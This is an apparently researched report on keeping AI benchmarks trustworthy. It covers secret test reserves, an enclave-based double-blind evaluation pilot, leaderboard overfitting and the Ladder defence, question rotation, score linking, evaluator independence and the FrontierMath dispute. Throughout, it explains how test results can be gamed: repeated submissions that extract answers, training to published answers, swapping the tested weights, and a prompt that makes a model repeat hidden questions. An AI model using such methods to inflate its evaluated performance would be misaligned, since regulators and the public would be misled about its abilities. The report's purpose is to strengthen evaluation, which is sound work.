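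A private reserve is useful mainly because it allows that comparison. Humanity's Last Exam published 2,500 questions and held others back to check whether models had overfitted to the public ones. A reserve chosen at random from the original pool should be about as hard as the public part, which is difficult to achieve with twin questions written later. The reserve has to be large, though, because for a model that answers about 40% of the questions correctly, comparing 500 reserve questions with 2,500 public ones would reveal only gaps of nearly five percentage points or more. Once its creators use it to test closed models through an interface, the reserve becomes semi-private too.

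Researchers often don't report both public and private scores, even when they could. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, found that scores dropped by 10–20% from public to private tasks, but only 13 of 66 papers gave both figures. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that its solver scored 76.1% on the 120 public tasks its developers had used for tuning and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, which the paper takes as a sign of limited overfitting. With so few tasks in each set, the margin of error on that gap is about 11 points either way, so the result is compatible with no overfitting or with quite a lot.

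### Questions that are hard to train on

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. When a language model reads a question, it computes numbers for each token and stores them so that it doesn't have to reprocess the text for every word of its answer. A benchmark's creators would run each question through an "anchor model" and publish these stored numbers, along with the correct answer in plain text. Ordinary training needs the words of the question, so a developer that collected the file by accident would have nothing useful to train on. To test a different model, a developer would convert the numbers using a mapping computed from the two models' weights.

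The numbers take up far more space than the text. For a model with seven billion parameters, 100,000 tokens would need about 50 gigabytes. Al-Lawati and colleagues think compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes. They have not built such a benchmark, and their evidence that the conversion would work comes from related techniques.

The encoding may not hide the questions either. Researchers have reconstructed text from stored numbers of this kind, although the attack works much less well on newer model designs. Someone running the anchor model might also recover a question by adding an instruction to repeat it. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest withholding the anchor model's weights in sensitive cases, but then everyone else would have to rely on its owner to do the encoding. A developer could also keep the stored numbers fixed and train its model to produce the published answer to each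 encoded question. The proposal therefore looks more useful against accidental contamination than against cheating. It also works poorly for tests of agents, including many tests of dangerous abilities, because each action changes what the model sees next.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

In August 2026 Google let two outside bodies test one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with questions that Google was not supposed to see. The model was small, inexpensive and more than a year old, since Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The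 Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests.

The tests ran inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that no software can read, including software run by the cloud company that owns the machine. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the programs running on it, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. Before sending any data, a user can check this fingerprint to confirm that the machine is running the agreed programs, a step known as attestation.

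An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company. In a double-blind test it also has to protect two users from each other, and Trask and colleagues describe how the procedure does this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and each prepares its own material.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
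3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practice on.
5. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and any code for analyzing the replies.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. It may contain blacked-out passages, but these can use only operations from an approved list, such as adding numbers, that can't send data out.
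7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose.

The evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted and graded the responses in its own test. It then gave Google a confidential report with its observations and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

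The technical report's main result is that the procedure worked with confidential material from two organizations, apparently for the first time with a closed model of this kind. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. The report doesn't give a safety score for the model. It puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure taken from Nvidia's account of its hardware rather than measured during the pilot. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

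### What the evaluators still had to trust

Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim. Gemini relied on some of Google's proprietary code, and the engineers decided that replacing it with open code would take too much work. As a result, nobody could inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this, but had to trust that the uninspected code would not copy the prompts.

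The fingerprint had weaknesses too. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not rebuild it to check that the fingerprint matched, because each build uses private signing keys.

The usual argument for enclaves is that spying on one would require the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer to work together. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which the evaluators were hiding their questions. Using another company's cloud would avoid this, but Google would then have to trust that company's machines with its model's weights.

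None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. It had little to gain from cheating on a confidential test of an old, cheap model, and much to lose if caught. The gaps would matter more in a test that decided whether a new flagship model could go on sale. An enclave alone also doesn't show that the developer loaded the same model it sells. Bucknall and colleagues point out that companies might have reason to swap versions, so a regulator would need a way to match the tested weights to the product. The largest models would also need many connected enclaves, whereas the pilot used a single graphics processor.

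Even so, the procedure improves on an ordinary interface. AVERI put its questions to a closed model, and they are probably still secret, so AVERI may be able to reuse them.

### How scores wear out a secret test

A test can wear out even if no developer ever reads it, because each score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a server marks a test of 500 yes-or-no questions and reports exact scores. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject uploads random answers. If a set scores below 50%, the entrant reverses every answer in it, which brings it above 50%. The sets then average about 51.8%, purely through luck. But the entrant can now take a vote among all the sets on each question, and the small advantages add up. After *k* submissions on *n* questions, the majority answers will score about

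Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*))),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. With 100 submissions the score is about 64%, and with 500 it is about 79%. On new questions the same entrant would still get 50%.

Few developers would do this on purpose. But a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score is doing something similar, because some of those changes raise it only by happening to suit the particular questions.

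Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, deals with this by dividing the test in two. Entrants see live scores on one part, and the other part decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a way to keep an ongoing leaderboard accurate by revealing less. The organizer chooses a margin, such as two percentage points, and does the following with every submission:

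1. Mark it and keep the result private.
2. Compare the result with the score now on display for that entrant.
3. If the new result is higher by more than the margin, display it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, leave the old score on display.

Suppose an entrant's first submission scores 70.6%, which the leaderboard shows as 70%. The second scores 71.4%, but the display doesn't change because that isn't more than two points above 70%. The third scores 74.6% and appears as 74%. The fourth scores 68%, and the display stays at 74%. The entrant can't tell that the second submission was slightly better than the first or that the fourth was much worse than the third.

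The random guesser needs to know which sets of answers scored above 50%, but the Ladder soon stops showing this. Once a lucky set has raised the displayed score to 54%, another must score above 56% to change it, and fewer than one random set in 250 does. Blum and Hardt proved that their method keeps the displayed score close to the true accuracy of the entrant's best submission, and they tested it on submissions from a Kaggle competition.

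This protection requires a larger test. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error within *ε* takes roughly *M*/*ε*³ questions, where *M* is the number of accounts one entrant controls, ignoring factors that grow slowly. For a test used once, the number grows only with 1/*ε*². Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes eight times as many questions instead of four, and an entrant with eight accounts doubles the error on a test of fixed size. A regulator can probably prevent multiple accounts more easily than a website can, since it knows which companies it is dealing with. It could also limit the number of attempts and report only whether a model passed, though a company that failed would then have little idea what to fix.

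Small tests are the most vulnerable to overfitting. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that its organizers acknowledged this risk. Random guessing would fail on those puzzles because they don't have yes-or-no answers, but many small adjustments could still raise the score a little.

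### What happened to ImageNet

Reused tests often wear out more slowly than the theory allows. Researchers had used the same ImageNet test pictures for years before *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) retested models on new pictures, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Scores fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking barely changed. A similar retest on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, lowered accuracy by 3 to 15 points.

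Each extra point on the old test went with more than a point on the new one, which suggests that repeated use did not cause the drop. If it had, researchers would increasingly have been fitting their models to the old test's pictures, and later improvements should have carried over poorly to the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the models coped badly with the difference.

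This is good evidence that years of ordinary research don't necessarily ruin a test, but ImageNet had advantages that many AI tests lack. Its usual test set has 50,000 pictures. On a yes-or-no test of that size, 500 submissions would raise the random guesser's score to only about 53%. The researchers were also competing for publications, not market approval. And their models learned from ImageNet's own training pictures, not from a copy of the web that might include the test, so the result doesn't show what happens when answers leak.

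The experiment is less reassuring for certification, because a regulator that used the new pictures with the old pass mark would have failed models as good as those it had approved the year before.

### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

A study of 60 language benchmarks seems to show that secrecy does little to prevent saturation, the state in which a benchmark no longer separates the best models from one another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and advised creators not to rely on private test sets alone. In the accompanying slides of the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) go further, listing private test sets under "myth busting" and writing that they have "no protective effect" once people know what kind of questions to expect.

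Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to support that conclusion. Of the 60, 29 were saturated. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, a result that favorable to secrecy would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A simple count of saturated benchmarks therefore could not have shown a statistically significant protective effect, however strong the effect was. Akhtar and colleagues also compared finer scores and adjusted for other factors such as age, but that analysis still depends on the same four private benchmarks.

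The number of saturated benchmarks is also uncertain. The researchers took the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each benchmark and divided it by its standard error. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is

exp(−*R*²).

The index is close to 1 if the top five models are too close to tell apart and close to 0 if they clearly differ. A benchmark counts as saturated at 0.7 or above. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated the standard error as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*. Suppose the best model gets 90% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth gets 88%. That gap is 4.5 standard errors, so the models clearly differ and the index should be almost 0. With the adjustment, the test counts as having 100 questions and the index is about 0.82. When the researchers used the real sizes instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the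 same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of the study's five.

Larger tests were less saturated, and tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Of tests more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Even a study of saturation with many more private benchmarks would not settle whether secrecy prevents contamination, because the two are different failures. A perfectly secret test will still become saturated if the best models all learn to do the task. Contamination can also make models easier to tell apart, if one was trained on the answers and its rivals were not. Saturation matters more to developers who use a benchmark to choose between models than to a regulator with a pass mark, who may not mind it at all. If every model scores 97%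 on a test that requires 80%, the test can't rank them, but it can still show that they meet the standard, provided the scores aren't inflated.

The study fits the earlier evidence that developers can train for the format of a hidden test. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that this kind of exposure drives saturation, though they say their data can't identify the cause.

### The case against secrecy

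Outsiders can't find and correct errors in a test that is kept secret. OpenAI established how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were faulty only after engineers reviewed them one by one. A hidden test may have just as many faults, and fewer people will be able to notice them. Suppose 5% of a secret test's answer keys are wrong and the pass mark is 80%. A model that answers 82% of the questions correctly will score about 78% and fail. Its developer might suspect an error in the test but couldn't identify it.

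The objection becomes stronger as the secrecy improves. In an ordinary test through an interface, the developer can at least see the questions and its model's answers. In the double-blind pilot, Google could see neither, so it could not challenge AVERI's grades. That hardly mattered when the result was a confidential report, but a company refused permission to sell a product would reasonably want to see the evidence.

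Secret tests can also be unfair. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that private testing limits how often people can run a test and adds costs that fall more heavily on open-source developers. For these reasons, some researchers want everything public and would deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions.

Truong and colleagues reply that a benchmark can hide its content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) and still publish its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). Their model is the SAT, the US college admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outside specialists check the test for errors and bias. NIST likewise hides its face pictures but publishes its methods and detailed results, including differences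 between demographic groups.

By contrast, they found that SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI, requires more trust. Scale describes its general approach and the fields it tests, and it tries to exclude models that may already have been exposed to the prompts. But other researchers can't repeat the tests or examine particular failures.

Publishing the design is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows what a secret test measures. It doesn't help much with a wrong answer key, because individual questions can be faulty even when the specification is sound. Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring thresholds, which seems unworkable for a regulator, because a company that must reach a pass mark has to be able to find out what it is.

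To deal with individual errors, a regulator could have experts who don't work for any developer read the whole test under a duty of confidentiality, and let a company that fails ask them to review its model's answers. The double-blind procedure could allow this, since the parties decide beforehand who receives the results. The company would still have to trust the reviewers, but that is better than having to trust the evaluator alone. The company could also see its scores by subject, so it would at least know where to look for a problem.

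Some questions would have to stay secret even if contamination were not a problem. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain instructions that would also help a human attacker. Publishing such tests is not a realistic alternative, so the quality of the confidential review matters even more.

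## Replacing test questions over time

Even a secret test becomes less reliable as scores and leaks reveal its contents, so some testers replace the questions on a schedule. New questions can come from recent events, altered versions of old questions, competitions with a deadline, or a bank of questions that testers use for one round and then publish. Each method limits how long a leaked question can distort scores. But replacing questions makes it harder to compare this year's score with last year's, which is a problem for a regulator with a fixed pass mark.

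### New questions from recent events

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records the date of each contest. It tests a model only on problems published after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer doesn't disclose the cutoff. Thousands of people attempt these problems in the contests, which helps to expose unclear wording. The benchmark leaves out the hardest problems and any that rely on pictures or accept several answers, and it runs each program on an average of 17 test cases.

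Some models did much worse on the newer LeetCode problems, and GPT-4o's scores dropped right around its cutoff. Comparing old and new questions can mislead, though, because scores can fall even when no answers have leaked. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the older questions, because models know more about the period near their cutoff and that knowledge gradually becomes outdated.

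Zhang and Stadie separate the two effects by looking for a sudden change in scores at the model's own cutoff and subtracting any change in other models' scores at the same date. Leaked answers should stop helping abruptly at the cutoff, whereas stale knowledge should lower scores gradually. They compared LiveCodeBench problems from the 160 days before and after each model's cutoff. The older problems gave GPT-4o an advantage of 9.0 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an advantage of 9.5, and neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested. This is much better evidence of contamination than a simple drop in scores.

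LiveCodeBench seems to have stopped adding problems. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the latest release in July 2026 had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. Zhang and Stadie give GPT-5.5's cutoff as December 2025, so none of the problems is newer than its training data. The testing company Vals AI now lists the benchmark as archived. Even when updates were regular, few problems were new to the latest models. The last release added 175, and a model that solves 80% of 175 problems has a standard error of 3 points. (SWE-rebench applies the same approach to recent software problems from GitHub.)

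*MathArena* (2025) describes a similar project that uses mathematics contests. It reports testing more than 50 models on 2025 contests for about $2,000 in fees. It also compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a US contest for school students. Many models did 10–20% better than expected on the 2024 problems, which the paper attributes to contamination. But each edition has only 30 problems, so differences between the two sets could explain some of the gap. Testing more models does little to rule this out, because they all answer the same problems.

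MathArena was still adding contests in 2026. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes MathArena's set from the February 2026 HMMT, another school contest. MathArena checked the transcribed problems by hand and left out those that required proofs, which reduced the set to 33. For a score of 80% on 33 problems, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so a single contest is too small for a precise pass mark.

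### Replacing one sixth of the questions each month

LiveBench is a broader test that draws on recent mathematics contests, research papers, news articles and datasets. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that LiveBench's creators replace about one sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test changes in roughly six months. They use only questions whose answers a computer can check. They also withhold new questions for a month, so part of the test is always private.

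Suppose a test has 600 questions, and on the first of every month its creators replace the oldest 100. They publish each batch a month after its first use, so a question stays in the test for at most six months, and for at most five after publication. This limits how much of the test can appear in a model's training data, but some of it still can. The June test, for example, contains the batches from January to June. Training data that ends on March 31 could have included the January and February batches, a third of the test.

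The June test shares 500 questions with the May test, 300 with the March test and none with the test from the previous December. A model that scored 78% in December and one that scored 80% in June answered entirely different questions, so the second model may not be better.

The six-month limit depends on always removing the oldest questions first. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that tasks that are easiest for models also get priority for replacement, so a hard question could stay longer. Replacing easy tasks keeps the test difficult for new models, but it also makes a fixed pass mark stricter over time.

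LiveBench's first two updates barely changed the ranking of models. The rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and average scores fell by about 1.2%. But the first update added only 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. Most of the test was the same each time, so these figures don't show that the ranking would stay the same if every question were replaced.

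Publication of new questions may also have fallen behind schedule. SourcePulse's *LiveBench*, a summary of the project's software, indicates that in early 2026 the newest public questions were still from November 2024. The creators may have newer private questions, but anyone using the public version gets questions that have been online for over a year.

### Altered versions of old questions

A tester who has no source of new questions can alter old ones, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem or having a language model reword it. This takes little enough work to do before every test, although someone has to check that the altered questions have correct answers and are about as hard as the originals. LiveBench also includes automatically generated tasks. In one, models correct typos in text from recent research papers, so updating it takes little more than a new batch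 of papers.

Rewording a question may stop a model from recalling its answer. Zhang and colleagues' study comparing ways of writing questions from dated documents also used o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing which programs would solve them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. Zhang and Stadie think rewriting reduces the benefit of leaked answers.

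*LiveBench* objects to changing only the numbers in existing problems, because the new versions still closely resemble problems in the training data and the test gets no harder as models improve. New contest problems have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the people who write them follow conventions and developers can train on years of earlier contests.

### Competitions with a deadline

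A competition can test models on material that didn't exist when developers submitted them. The organizers of the Konwinski Prize freeze the submitted models for three months, then test them on software problems reported on GitHub during that time. In CAFA 5, a biology competition, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins, and the organizers scored the predictions months later against laboratory results published after the teams submitted them. The AI Mathematical Olympiad instead uses problems that mathematicians write for the event.

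Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that the field should rely less on fixed benchmarks and more on a steady supply of AI competitions. They did this work at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their main argument is still sound, because an answer can't leak before anyone knows it. They give no figures for how much worse models do on new questions than on old ones.

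Information about ordinary hidden test data can still leak. In a competition on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and used it to their advantage.

In the strictest competitions, organizers run submitted models on their own computers without network access, which rules out most closed models. A three-month wait might be acceptable for a major release but would be impractical for every small update.

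### Question banks with delayed publication

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a system called PeerBench, in which a network of testers, called validators, write and run tests in rounds of about a month. Each round works as follows:

1. Each validator writes secret questions and publishes a hash, a code computed from the file. Anyone who later gets the file can recompute the code to check that the validator hasn't changed the questions.
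2. The validator tests the models. Only models that came out before the validators wrote the questions are eligible.
3. A public random draw selects some questions for early release. Other validators check them against the hash and repeat the tests.
4. At the end of the round, validators publish all the questions and answers, and never use them again.

Validators also pay a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct. Because each question counts only once, it matters much less that developers can read prompts sent through their interfaces. A question is no longer in use by the time it could enter a later model's training data. Outsiders can look for faulty questions after each round. But a validator could leak the questions to a developer beforehand, and the hash would not reveal it.

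PeerBench is a prototype, and Wohnig and colleagues report no comparison of scores on old and new questions. They also leave practical problems unsolved. Good questions are hard to write, so discarding all of them every month is expensive, and a model released during a round has to wait for the next round. They suggest submission fees and public funding to cover the costs.

### Linking scores from different versions

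To compare scores from two versions of a test, one has to know how much harder one version is than the other. A common solution in educational testing is to include some of the same questions in both. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for such tests, describes the chance of a correct answer with this formula:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

*P* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly. The model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*, are measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, *P* is 50%. The slope, *a*, determines how quickly *P* rises with ability. If a model's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, *P* is 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2.

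Suppose a January test and a July test share some questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every question has a slope of 1, that the shared questions are equally difficult to one another, and that the new questions are equally difficult to one another. Model A takes the January test and gets 70% of the shared questions right. Model B takes the July test and gets 80% of the shared questions and 70% of the new ones right.

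Rearranging the formula gives

θ − *b* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

Model A's ability is therefore 0.85 units above the difficulty of the shared questions, and model B's is 1.39 units above it, so B is better by 0.54 units. But B's ability is 0.85 units above the difficulty of the new questions, so the new questions are 0.54 units harder than the shared ones. A score of 80% on the old questions is equivalent to 70% on the new ones, and a regulator that required 80% in January could reasonably require 70% on the new questions in July.

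### When the shared questions have leaked

Those results could also mean that Model B is no better than A but has memorized the answers to a third of the shared questions. It would get all of those right and 70% of the rest, for a total of 80%. Its 70% on the new questions would then mean that they are no harder than the old ones. By lowering the pass mark to 70%, the regulator would have mistakenly relaxed the standard for B and for every later model that takes the new questions.

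This can easily happen because the shared questions are also the oldest. In the example with 600 questions, the 300 shared by the March and June tests have been in use longer than the rest of the June test. The jumps of 9 points or more on LiveCodeBench suggest that exposure can distort scores by about as much as in this example.

The regulator could find out which explanation is right by giving model A the new questions. If they are harder, A should get about 58% of them right, but if B memorized answers, A should get about 70%. Model A has to be older than both sets of questions, and the regulator needs an unchanged copy of it. Open models are convenient because anyone can store them. Haimes and colleagues similarly used older models to check that their new questions were as hard as the public ones.

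Such checks add to the cost of each update, and not everyone keeps old models in use. *LiveBench* limits its leaderboard to 40–50 models, with about two versions from each family, to keep it affordable to run about 200 questions on each model every month. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but it removes the older models that would be most useful for linking.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI, an organization that studies progress in AI, combines 41 benchmarks in its capabilities index, according to its *Overview*. It links the benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. If several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their results show which is harder, even if the two have no questions in common.

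The index uses the same formula, but *b* is the difficulty of a whole benchmark and *P* is a model's expected score on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The table shows the expected scores.

| Model's index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

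ARC-AGI separates models near this level more sharply, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calculates a range of plausible values for every other model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for differences in how benchmarks are scored, because a score near zero or 100% gives little information about how weak or strong a model is.

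Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models. They suspect it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A regulator could have the same problem with new questions, since it would need to know their difficulty before many models had attempted them.

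The links also depend on having enough models in common. Anthropic has an internal version of the index that includes many of its own tests. *Epoch AI*, a third-party profile of the organization of the same name, notes that the internal values aren't directly comparable with the public ones because there is too little overlap.

The index is useful for tracking progress over many years, but it would be awkward to use for a legal threshold. Epoch AI says that new data can slightly change a model's index value even if the model's own results stay the same. A model just below a threshold could cross it because of how other models performed. Epoch also warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, so the index overestimates some models. Linking the benchmarks doesn't correct for this. A specialized model may also have a low overall value despite being very capable in its own field,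 which would be a serious problem if the field were cyberattacks. Epoch publishes a separate cyber index.

### Keeping a pass mark stable

A regulator that replaces its questions can publish the old ones, so companies and outside experts can look for errors and check past decisions. It can also add neglected subjects, which gives developers less reason to prepare only for what the test covered before. But linking scores between versions assumes that both versions measure the same ability. If the regulator adds many biology questions to a programming test, it needs to set a new pass mark rather than convert the old one.

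Each link between test versions also adds error. If each monthly link has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent, the combined standard error after a year is √12, or about 3.5 points. That is almost twice the sampling error of a 500-question test for a model that scores 80%. A company that fails narrowly could argue, perhaps correctly, that its model would have passed an earlier version.

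The regulator could avoid accumulating errors by running the same stored models on every version of the test. It could even require a candidate to do at least as well as a named older model on the current questions. This standard would adjust automatically when the questions became harder. But the older model would eventually score too low to be a useful comparison, and the regulator would have to link its results to those of a stronger model.

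Annual updates would be cheaper than monthly ones, need fewer links and let more companies take the same version, but they would leave each question exposed for longer. Sculley and colleagues point out that many fields have no regular source of new material, so a regulator might have to pay experts to write every set. It would need a permanent budget for this, because once updates stop, as they seem to have for LiveCodeBench, a test soon has no questions newer than the latest models.

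## Who runs the test: independence, access and payment

Even if a regulator hides its questions and replaces them every year, the score can mislead if the company that built the model runs the test or decides whether anyone sees the result. The usual remedy is third-party evaluation. But an outside evaluator can be independent of the company in one respect and depend on it in another, so it helps to consider each respect separately.

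### Five parts of independence

Somebody has to write the questions, run the model, pay for the work and decide what to publish. The evaluator will want to test the company's next model too, so a company that can refuse access has some influence over the current report. The table shows who usually holds each of these powers when the model is closed.

| | Company tests itself | Contracted evaluator | Non-profit | State institute |
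|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the questions | Company | Evaluator, sometimes with company material | Non-profit | Institute, sometimes with company material |
| Runs the model | Company | Evaluator, usually on the company's servers | Non-profit, usually on the company's servers | Institute, usually on the company's servers |
| Pays | Company | Company | Mostly donors | Government |
| Controls publication | Company | Often the company, through a right of approval | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
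| Can lose access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the law guarantees it |

Real tests often mix these arrangements. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, it devised its own attack but tried it on harmful requests that OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. But one excerpt requires a tester to get written approval before publishing anything. It also treats the tester's own work, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. Another excerpt exempts noncommercial research on versions that are already public. A tester who finds a serious fault before release, when the finding could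 still affect the decision to release the model, may therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone else about it.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several, including METR's on GPT-5. A right of approval still makes favorable reports less informative. Suppose evaluators review ten models and find serious problems in three. If the companies block those three reports, the public sees seven accurate, favorable reports and doesn't know the others exist. Readers can't rule this out even if no company ever blocks a report.

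### What developers and outsiders each report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outsiders publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result properly). Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items. The team also interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

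Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. In a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as provider and year, the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 100 times lower for developers' reports than for outside evaluations, depending on the subject.

The researchers' search method probably explains much of that gap. They searched for outside evaluations of each subject, so an outside paper that ignored bias would not appear in the search for bias, while a developer's report that ignored bias scored zero. If outside papers had also scored zero for every subject they skipped, a thorough paper on a single subject would have averaged only 3/7, or 0.43. The results are good evidence that developers leave a lot out, but not that a typical outsider examines a model more broadly than its developer does. The scores also measure an evaluation's detail, not its quality.

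The trend in developers' own reports doesn't have this problem. The reports' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.0 in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Since companies had published such figures before, a lack of methods is unlikely to explain the decline. One interviewee said that companies run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

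Outsiders can measure bias by asking a model questions, but they can't observe how much electricity its training used or how much the people who labeled its data earned. Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labor, and outsiders published almost nothing on it either.

Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports by developers and bodies like METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI because those reports covered other subjects, such as biological weapons. So the study's figures don't show who provides better evidence about dangerous abilities.

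### FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath involved all five parts of independence. Epoch AI created the benchmark to test advanced mathematics, and Our World in Data notes that many of its problems might take a specialist hours or days. Only 12 of the benchmark's problems are public.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the problems and solutions except for a reserve set. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore practice on a test its competitors couldn't see.

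Under the contract, Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's FrontierMath score that December. Epoch then named OpenAI as a funder, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch admits that the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have done so more systematically.

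The issue became widely known in January 2025 through a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch replied there that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and a reader advised Epoch to get that in writing. An OpenAI employee said the company had not trained on the problems or used them to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Nobody has shown that this was false. But a promise not to train on a test is hard for outsiders to check, and it still allows a company with the problems and answers to use them to pick the best-scoring version of its model. OpenAI said it had not done this for o1 or o3, though the agreement, as Epoch described it, covered only training.

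Epoch's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch had not finished this set when the dispute began, and the project's leader said Epoch could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on these problems. OpenAI would still own the problems and see the questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

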